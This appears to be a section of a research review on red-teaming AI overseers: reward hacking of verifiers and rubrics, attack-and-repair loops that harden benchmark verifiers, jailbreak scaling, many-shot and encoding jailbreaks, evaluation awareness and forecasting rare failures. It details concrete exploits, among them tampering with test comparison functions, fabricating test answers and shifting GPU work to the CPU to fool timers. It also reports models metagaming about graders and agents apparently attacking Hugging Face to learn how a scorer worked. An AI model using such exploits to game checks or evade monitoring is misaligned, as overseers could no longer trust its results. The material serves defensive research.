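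Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, are more hopeful about testing the overseer first. They trained 4-billion-parameter policies to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program can calculate exactly which features of a request mattered. One flawed verifier checked whether the features an explanation cited were enough to justify the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. In tests on prepared texts before training, it preferred the worse of two explanations about 21 percent of the time.

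As the researchers predicted, the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The flawed verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained with the exact score rose to 0.871 on average. The tests on prepared texts, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted what kind of failure each verifier would cause but didn't reliably predict how severe it would be.

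This conflicts with the results on exposure less than it seems to. Almost any policy can add irrelevant features to an explanation, so a red team can safely assume that the policy's propensity to do so will be high enough. The trial also involved the policy itself. Tests of the overseer alone are most useful for flaws that take little skill to exploit, and much less useful when only later policies will be able to produce a convincing fake.

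### Does a larger policy exploit more?

A 2022 study gave reasons to expect sudden changes as policies improve. The researchers varied the agents' size, their training time, how finely they could control their actions and how clearly they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often earned a higher score from a flawed reward while doing worse on the real objective. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed qualitatively at a certain threshold of capability, called a phase transition, and its real performance dropped sharply.

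A more recent experiment found no such threshold. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts a good answer should mention. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly started to credit and measured how much of that credit three frontier judges unanimously rejected.

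On medical questions with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent for a policy with 7 billion parameters. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. The frontier judges did rate the larger policies' answers as better. Each size was trained only once, so chance could be hiding a modest difference between sizes.

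Changing the verifier mattered much more than changing the size of the policy. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions. Across the medical and scientific runs, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely touched on the right topic.

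This is encouraging for predicting a successor's failures, because the kinds of failure found in the weak verifier would have covered most of those in the strong one. But the categories are broad, and a language model helped derive them from both verifiers' failures. A red team that had to choose its categories before seeing the strong verifier's failures might have covered fewer of them.

Upgrading the verifier also can't fix what the rubric leaves out. After the policy was trained against the strong verifier on medical questions, frontier judges using the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more false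 claims. A red team could have found this gap by submitting a long, inaccurate answer to either verifier.

The two findings on size may be compatible because they involve exploits of different difficulty. Satisfying half of a criterion takes little skill, and policies of all three sizes already had a high propensity to get credit for such answers at the first measurement, so there was no threshold to cross. Sudden changes are more likely when an exploit is too difficult for weaker policies. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, similarly predicts that difficult hacks will become more common once models can carry them out.

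A gradual gain in skill can cause what looks like a sudden change in behaviour, because it can sharply raise a flaw's exposure. Suppose an overseer accepts convincing descriptions of unread logs. If a policy can't write one, the exposure of that flaw is zero, however often the overseer would accept one. If a slightly better policy writes them in 3 percent of its responses and the overseer accepts 80 percent of them, exposure rises to about 6, which was more than enough for exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems.

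The results may also conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. The 2022 experiments recorded drops in real performance, while the rubric study's comparison of policy sizes tracked the share of new credit that was undeserved. That share can rise equally at every size even if larger policies do better work overall. The rubric study also covered only one family of models, and a threshold could lie below 7 billion parameters or above 32 billion.

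A direct test would train policies of several sizes against an overseer with two known flaws, one that any policy can exploit and one that requires a skill the smallest policies lack. If difficulty explains the conflict, policies of all sizes should exploit the easy flaw about equally, and only those above a certain size should exploit the hard one. Before training, the researchers would also have to give the overseer handmade examples that exploit the hard flaw. If the overseer accepted them, the flaw would have existed before training, and only the policy's ability to exploit it would be new.

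## How much a weak red team finds of what a stronger attacker will use

Handmade examples can reveal only the flaws that an early red team thinks of. Researchers can find out how much a weaker attacker misses by letting it find and repair as many flaws as it can, then bringing in a stronger attacker. Zeng and colleagues did this with the verifiers that grade agent tasks, including the 102 terminal tasks whose grading they had moved into a separate sandbox. These tasks come from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

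### Fifteen rounds of attack and repair

The weaker model was GPT-5.6-Luna, which both attacked and repaired the verifiers. For each task, the procedure ran as follows:

1. A script runs a known correct solution and notes which files it changes. From these it draws up a list of files that may pass from the agent's workspace to the verifier's sandbox.
2. Luna gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. It can read the verifier's source code and the file list, but can't edit them. A judge model checks whether a rewarded attempt really cheated.
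3. Luna then studies the successful attack and proposes a change to the verifier, the file list or the agent's workspace.
4. A reviewer model rejects changes that weaken the checks or alter what counts as finishing the task. The changed verifier must also accept every stored honest solution, and a fresh solver must be able to complete the task honestly without seeing the source. If a change fails, Luna gets the reasons and up to three more tries.
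5. The next round of attacks targets the repaired verifier. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if Luna can no longer cheat.

Three stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts per task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Can it read the verifier's source? | Original verifier | After isolation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
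| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

A weaker model therefore found and closed many of the holes that stronger models would have used. Closing them did little damage to honest work, since the stronger models' honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels. But many holes remained. When Opus 5 could read the source, it beat 101 of the 102 isolated verifiers at least once in three attempts, and it still beat 73 of them after the full loop.

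The attacker's knowledge still matters after the full loop. Opus 5 succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts when it worked from publicly documented exploits, 12.1 percent when it had only the task, and 63.1 percent when it had the source. The 12.1 percent figure seems the most relevant to a policy in training, which usually can't read its verifier's source. It could be too low for a long training run, though, because a policy can make thousands of scored attempts and learn from each one, while Opus 5 had three. Whether the policy goes on to exploit a hole also depends on its exposure, as Lyu and colleagues found with judges.

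### Why the weaker attacker did so well

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time and had Opus 5 attack the resulting verifiers. They also tried replacing the loop with a single repair.

| Version of the procedure | Opus 5's attacks with the source | Its attacks without the source | Its honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 96.1% | 30.1% | 94.4% |
| Full loop | 63.1% | 12.1% | 91.2% |
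| Luna attacks without the source | 91.2% | 25.8% | 93.8% |
| Luna can't change the file list | 86.6% | 24.2% | 93.8% |
| No isolation | 92.8% | 33.3% | 91.2% |
| No validation of repairs | 57.5% | 7.5% | 71.2% |
| One repair, with validation | 83.3% | 24.5% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without validation | 72.5% | 18.6% | 83.0% |

Access to the source made the biggest difference to what Luna could find. The loop cut Opus 5's success rate by 33 percentage points beyond what isolation had achieved when Luna could see the source, but by only about 5 points when it couldn't. The loop without source access also cost about a third as much ($0.54 per task, compared with $1.45), presumably because Luna found fewer exploits and so made fewer repairs. Information can evidently make up for some lack of skill, so a red team weaker than the future attacker should see everything about the overseer that its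 developers can show it.

For a program, this means the code. A red team could not simply read an amplified overseer in the same way. It could study the instructions to the person and the copies, the transcripts of their subquestions, and the rules for combining answers, but much of the overseer's behaviour would come from a neural network's weights. Access to the weights allows gradient-based attacks, although those attacks easily miss the most persistent weakness in Tamber and colleagues' reward model.

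Unvalidated repairs gave the lowest attack rate in the table, but Opus 5's honest success fell to 71.2 percent because the repaired verifiers rejected legitimate work. Replaying old solutions doesn't catch every such mistake. In a task to write an image classifier, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions. A fresh solver then wrote a valid program that needed an extra file, which the new file list left out. Luna added the file to the list and kept the new checks against cheating. An overseer of security reports could pass a similar test on old honest reports and still reject an honest report in a new format.

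### Repeated repair and one-off repair

For the single repair, Luna made up to 45 attempts on the isolated verifier, which stayed the same throughout, and collected up to 15 successful attacks. It then repaired the verifier once, using all of them. This resembles a developer red-teaming an early overseer thoroughly, fixing every failure found and moving on.

With validation, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts when it could read the source. The full loop reduced that rate to 76.8 percent after two rounds and 72.9 percent after five. The five-round rate was about the same as for a single repair without validation, but honest success was 91.8 percent instead of 83.0. The loop cost about six times as much as the single repair, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to repeated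 searching.

Repeated searching found more attacks on a task that asked the agent to fix a calculation in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Even after isolation, the whole project folder passed to the verifier, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. Luna's first repair passed on only the file the agent was supposed to fix and gave the verifier separate tests. Luna then found that the submitted file could disable the function that compared answers. After Luna replaced that function, it found that the file could interfere with the replacement too. Later attacks made up answers to the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. Luna responded by checking correctness independently and requiring every test to finish.

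The single repair of the same task also gave the verifier its own tests, but left the comparison function open to tampering. With access to the source, Opus 5 cheated that version in all three attempts and the loop's final version in none. A red team that had attacked only the first version could have named "submitted code tampers with the checks" as a failure class, which would have covered the next few attacks but not the made-up answers. It probably wouldn't have identified the comparison function as a weakness, because replacing the tests was enough to beat the verifier.

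Later rounds helped less, at least against attackers without the source. Opus 5's success rate without the source fell from 30.1 to 13.1 percent in the first five rounds, then only to 12.1 percent in the next ten. With the source, it kept falling, from 72.9 percent after five rounds to 67.0 after ten and 63.1 after fifteen. More rounds might have lowered it further, but only by repairing flaws that Luna can find.

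### An attack that the weaker model missed

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, and on 53 from KernelBench, in which an agent rewrites a calculation to run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). On SETA, Opus 5's success rate with the source fell from 95.1 percent after isolation to 74.2 percent after the loop. On KernelBench, where a slightly different weaker model, GPT-5.6-Terra, did the repairs, it fell from 92.5 to 81.1 percent.

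Opus 5 beat 47 of the 53 hardened KernelBench verifiers at least once when it could see their source code, but none when it couldn't. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the procedure, tested its repaired verifiers against a stronger attacker that couldn't see the source code. On KernelBench, the same kind of test would have suggested that the problem was solved.

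In one KernelBench task, the agent had to speed up the calculation of an average. Terra first found ways to tamper with the stored correct answers and with the reference program. After repairs, it found that a submission could compute correctly while the verifier checked its answers, then return zeros while the verifier timed it. After the verifier began checking the timed answers too, a submission could still compute the result once and reuse it. Terra's fifth repair supplied fresh data for every timed run. After its next three attacks failed, the loop stopped and labelled the verifier "robust".

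Opus 5 then found another way to cheat. It moved the calculation to the CPU, which the timer didn't measure, and gave the GPU almost nothing to do. Whether the weaker red team predicted this depends on how broadly it had defined its classes. "Falsifying the measured running time" covers the new attack, but "skipping the work during timed runs" doesn't, because Opus 5's submission did the work on the CPU. With the first definition, a developer might have thought to check what else the timer didn't measure.

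The success rates show how much protection the weaker model's findings gave. Across the three benchmarks, Opus 5 could originally cheat on 295 tasks without the source, and after hardening it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68 percent). Coverage can't be calculated from these rates because they don't show how many of the remaining attacks belonged to classes that Luna or Terra had already found.

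All of these tests changed the attacker and kept the same verifier, whereas in iterated amplification the overseer changes too. Distillation may not preserve a repair to an early overseer, while a repair to a program stays as written. In that respect, Zeng and colleagues' results are more favourable to early red-teaming than results from a real chain would be. But a stronger successor might notice attacks that an unchanging program never would.

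The choice of tasks also helped the weaker model. On Terminal Bench, Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that Luna could hack and could also solve when given the reference solution as a hint. A successor overseer is supposed to judge work that its predecessor couldn't judge, and an early red team may not know what an honest solution to such a task looks like, let alone how to fake one convincingly.

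### When the target outgrows the attacker

If the overseer is a model, a red team also has to deal with a target that gets smarter. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects jailbreaks across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairs and reported the same trends.

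The researchers fine-tuned 22 attacker models on close to 1,500 harmful examples so they would no longer refuse to take part. Each attacker then tried to get harmful answers to 50 requests from up to 29 targets, making up to 25 attempts per request and using four established methods that imitate human persuasion. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method.

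They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Because a percentage can't go above 100, they converted both the test scores and the success rates to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap δ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A separate straight line for each target fits the results well for most models. The median line is

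logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62 percent on the test. For an attacker at that level, the median line gives the following success rates:

| Target's test score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

Suppose a red team at the 62 percent level tests a target at the 90 percent level with 50 requests. At the success rate for this pairing, and if the requests are independent, the team has about a 3 in 10 chance of finding nothing. An attacker that scored 90 percent would succeed on about 31 percent of requests to the same target, and one that scored 95 percent would succeed on about 62 percent. The target has the same weaknesses in all three cases, so a clean result from the first team would mostly reflect the gap between the team and the target.

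If developers test a chain of overseers with the same red team, its success rate will therefore probably fall from one overseer to the next even if nobody repairs anything, and they could mistake this for growing security. The carry-over rate might fall for the same reason.

A better use of a weak red team is to test each overseer with attackers of several strengths and measure how quickly their success rate rises with capability. Extending that trend gives a forecast for attackers that don't exist yet. Panfilov and colleagues have some evidence that such forecasts work. A curve they fitted only to attacks on Qwen2.5 models closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But the closed models were all stronger than the attackers, so this is weak evidence about attackers that overtake their target. The forecast also gives only an overall success rate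 and doesn't identify the attacks.

The line has several exceptions. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training. Stronger attack methods let an attacker succeed across a wider gap. A weak model trained specifically to attack might also do better than its test score suggests, though such models have so far tended to transfer poorly to newer targets. At the widest gaps, where δ was below −3.5, success rates stayed at or under 20 percent. The median line would give about 0.1 percent there, but 50 requests are too few to check that.

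Applying jailbreak results to overseers adds more uncertainty. A smarter model may resist persuasion because it better understands what a user wants. Judges don't seem to benefit as reliably, since Li and colleagues found that attacks raised GPT-5's scores more often than GPT-4o's. If judging does follow a similar curve, the policy is the attacker to worry about. An early overseer might face a policy less capable than itself, but a later one might face a policy that has caught up with or overtaken it, and attacks would then succeed often.

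A red team made of models may also be weaker than its capability suggests, because the models may refuse to attack. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams, 2026) set models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters against each other in more than 6,000 exchanges, without first removing the attackers' safety training. Harm tended to be greater when the attacker was larger relative to the target, but the correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training. The attacker's refusal rate was much more strongly correlated with harm, at −0.93. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 59 percent of the time, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 0.3 percent of the time. When an automated red team reports few failures, developers should check that it actually attacked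 before they take the result as reassuring.

### When the overseer falls behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses four games between language models to estimate how often a weaker overseer succeeds. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, a group tries to identify the hidden enemy among its members. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

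For a model rated 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates are 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. These figures assume that developers choose the best number of intermediate overseers. Success generally becomes even less likely as the gap widens. Debate's success rate instead levels off near 50 percent, which is the rate a judge would get by guessing.

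The estimates multiply the chances of success at each step, which assumes that one overseer's errors don't affect the next. Nobody ran such a chain in the study, and the models were prompted to play their roles. Even so, the estimates show that success against an opponent of similar strength guarantees little. A red team only slightly stronger than the early overseer tests it across a small capability gap, so the overseer could have a good record against that team long before a much stronger policy arrives.

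### The cost of breaking a larger model

A red team's budget can limit it as much as its ability. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to jailbreak a model. They compared three methods:

- Templates wrap a request in one of eight standard disguises, such as a role-play.
- Rewriting is PAIR, in which an attacker model revises the request after each failure.
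- Gradient search is GCG, which uses the target's internals to optimise its string of characters.

The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. It gives the average computation per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, by the time the attack has worked on half of the 200 requests. The final success rate is the share of requests on which the attack worked within ten steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Templates: cost | Templates: final success | Rewriting: cost | Rewriting: final success | Gradient search: cost | Gradient search: final success |
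|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 33.9 | 97% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 38.9 | 97% | 399.7 | 73% |

The larger models took more effort to break with every method, but templates and rewriting still eventually worked on nearly all requests. Only gradient search became clearly less successful.

Gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, mostly because the larger model takes more compute to run. It has about 15 times as many parameters, and the compute for each search step is roughly proportional to the target's size, so the search needed only about a third more steps. The extra compute would be a minor obstacle for a well-funded attacker.

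A red team limited to 100 trillion operations per request could use gradient search to break the smallest model on more than half of the requests, but each of the two larger models on less than half. Templates would break the largest model on half of the requests with less than a quarter of that compute, so a team that tried only gradient search could overestimate the safety of larger models. Red teams should therefore report how much compute they used as well as what they found, and try the attacks that need little compute on every new overseer.

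Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested attacks from a small model on a newer, larger one. The strings that gradient search had found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15 percent of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and extra steps didn't raise the rate much. This is close to the rate at which attacks on a weak system carry over to its successor, and it is low, as it was between generations of Gemma. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives one source model in its method description and another in its results.

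Further training can also make a model easier to break without changing its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three successive training stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Templates worked on 50 percent of requests after training on example answers, 67 percent after further training on preferences, and 90 percent after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A red team that tested the first stage would have found the right method of attack but greatly underestimated how well it would work on the last.

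Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed effects on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. It cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 98 to 75 percent and barely changed that of templates, but raised that of gradient search from 36 to 67 percent. The safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, which may explain why it didn't protect the model against the strings of characters that gradient search produces. A red team would have judged the new version safer or more dangerous depending on whether it tried only rewriting or only gradient search.

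## Failures that could not have been seen in a weaker system

More computation, a stronger attacker or access to the source code can help a red team find flaws that a system already has, but not failures that the system is still too weak to produce. For example, an early overseer can't obey an instruction hidden in an encoding that it can't read. A later overseer that can read the encoding could obey the instruction, causing a context disaster that no amount of early testing would have revealed.

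One can judge how often a failure could not have been seen in a weaker system by asking which ability each known failure requires, whether weaker systems showed any measurable sign of the failure, and whether anyone forecast it. The signs matter because a failure that looks new may also have occurred in weaker systems, but too rarely to notice.

### Text that a weaker model can't read

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails, one of which is a conflict between objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Any model that follows instructions could fail in this way, so a red team could find such failures early.

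The other reason, mismatched generalisation, depends on the model's ability. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read a standard text encoding that probably never appeared in their safety training, so they could understand a harmful request in that encoding but had not learned to refuse it. A model that can't decode the request gives an irrelevant answer. Wei and colleagues label such answers "unclear" and don't count them as successful attacks, so a red team that tried the encoding on such a model would not have found the failure.

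The usual safety figures did not reveal these failures either. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. But new attacks based on the two reasons worked on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues adapted from the companies' own red-teaming, and on over 96 percent of the requests they tested overall.

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models might make the mismatch worse unless developers extended safety training to match. Some developers seem to have done so for simple disguises, since static obfuscation had almost stopped working on the two Anthropic models Franco tested it on. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that the mismatch remains, and that attacks that fail individually may succeed in combination.

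A model that can't read an encoding can't show this failure, but developers can reproduce its cause in a weak system. They could teach a small model a made-up notation using only harmless text, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests written in that notation. If it doesn't, they should expect the same problem with any notation the successor learns by itself. They could likewise teach an overseer of security reports to read a new log format, then check whether it still rejects unsupported claims about logs in that format.

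### Very long prompts

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. An attacker can exploit this by filling a prompt with hundreds of examples of a model doing what it should refuse to do. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) explains that this became feasible only when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once.

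Models with short context windows did show a measurable sign of many-shot jailbreaking. The negative log-probability of a particular harmful answer falls as a power law in the number of examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and pointed out that researchers can use it to estimate the effect of more examples than a model's window can hold.

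Suppose a model given n examples produces the harmful answer with probability p, where −ln p = 16/√n (the numbers are invented). With 4 examples, it gives the harmful answer about once in 3,000 attempts. With 16 examples the probability is 1.8 percent, and with 256 it is 37 percent. A team that tried 4 examples and recorded only whether the model refused would probably have seen no failures. If it had recorded the probabilities for 4, 8 and 16 examples, it could have forecast the problem before anyone built a model that could read 256.

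The power law was published after context windows had already grown, so it is evidence that the failure could have been forecast, not that anyone did so. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of Anil and colleagues' work, adds that larger models often need fewer examples for the attack to work, perhaps because they are better at in-context learning. A successor could therefore be more vulnerable even with the same context window. For current models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It gives no figures and doesn't mention many-shot attacks.

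Amplified overseers may face a similar problem because they read long transcripts of earlier questions and answers. If a transcript contains hundreds of lenient approvals, a copy of the model may continue the pattern. A red team could measure how much more lenient the early overseer becomes after 4, 8 and 16 such approvals, and extrapolate to hundreds.

### Recognising a test

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned that a capable AI might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had increased during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. The share of alignment test runs in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although this part of the training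 included no alignment tests.

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that o3 never described capability tests as alignment tests, so it hadn't simply started to take every test for an alignment test. But on both kinds of test, it did more and more of what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its work. In one test, metagaming increased even though the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

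A red team that studied o3 early in this training would have seen it mention an alignment test in about 1 run in 50, so the behaviour was rare in the weaker version but not absent. But extending the trend to later models would have been risky. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also found that metagaming increased across versions of o3, but was no more common in the newer GPT-5.5 than in the late version of o3.

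Later training can also hide the behaviour. In a test where the model has a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent late in o3's capability training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

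Researchers can also look for awareness inside a model. To build a linear probe, they compare the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts, such as tests and ordinary use, and find the direction in which the activity differs. The probe then scores new prompts by how far their activity lies in that direction. A common measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

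Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In every model, the best probe separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign that the model had recognised a test.

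The signal was already present in the base versions of two Olmo 3 models, which had not been trained as assistants, even though fewer than 1 percent of their answers hinted at a test. A prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, ratings of how clearly the answers expressed awareness of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A red team that read only a weak model's answers could therefore miss a sign that a probe would detect.

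### Does awareness grow smoothly with size?

Developers could forecast evaluation awareness from small models if it grew smoothly with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that it grew as a power law. They said this would allow people to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. They left out the Qwen models, whose results didn't fit the trend, partly because earlier research suggested that Qwen had seen some test data during training.

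*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) disputes the power law. Manek used the same set of test questions on 11 models, including three sizes of Gemma 2 and six of Qwen 2.5, a family that Chaudhary and colleagues left out. He also asked the models directly whether each question came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked directly |
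|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Someone who had tested the three smallest Qwen models would have expected the 7-billion-parameter model to have a high AUROC, but it had the lowest in the family. In Gemma 2, both measures fell as model size increased. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, although he can't rule out that they had learned about AI tests more generally.

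In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models chat transcripts and asked which came from tests. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance. The AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans.

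Some of this apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. When test prompts and ordinary prompts each came in both benchmark and casual styles, the best AUROC fell to 0.622 and several of the better models fell to about chance. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with real chats, so format may also account for part of the signal they found.

Size is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how well a successor will recognise tests. A red team can still find out how a weak model would react if it recognised a test, by telling it that it is being tested. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their answers, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0 to 13.2 percent. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2 percent. The models may have been reacting to any sign that the request was serious, so this is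 weak evidence that they would behave better only in tests.

Training examples can also pass on the habit of mentioning tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a forum post, reports that after pretraining, about 1 percent of the model's written reasoning on safety prompts mentioned a test. The share was much higher in the next stage, in which the model learned from example answers written by another model. Of the examples for safety prompts, 21 percent mentioned a test. The model's share fell in the following stage, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

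Distillation in iterated amplification could have the same effect. Developers could search the training answers for remarks about being tested, but this would not remove awareness the model never put into words.

### Unreadable reasoning and an attack on a scorer

Two reports from 2026 concern much more capable systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how an automated scorer worked.

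People had some warning of the first problem. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". The paper identified the risk, but not when it would arise or in which model.

The attack surprised at least one of its investigators (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*), but its apparent motive was less new. About four months earlier, Schoen and Nitishinskaya had described versions of o3 that speculated about hidden tests and searched their surroundings for a grader. A red team that studied o3 could have identified "trying to find out how the scorer works" as a failure class. It would have had much less basis for predicting that a large group of agents would break into another company to do so, because that required hacking skill and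 a way to coordinate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in a small test but almost certain to appear in wide use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast them. It works because a prompt that produces a safe answer today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one tomorrow. The procedure is as follows:

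1. Choose a behaviour and collect test prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will face later.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. This can come from sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
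4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ψ(n) = c + d ln n, where ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds.
5. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back to a probability.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow this pattern, which implies that −ln p is a power law in n, the same form as in the many-shot attacks.

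Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01 percent, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.1 percent. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three-quarters of its previous value. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by three-quarters again.

| Number of prompts (invented example) | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
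|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
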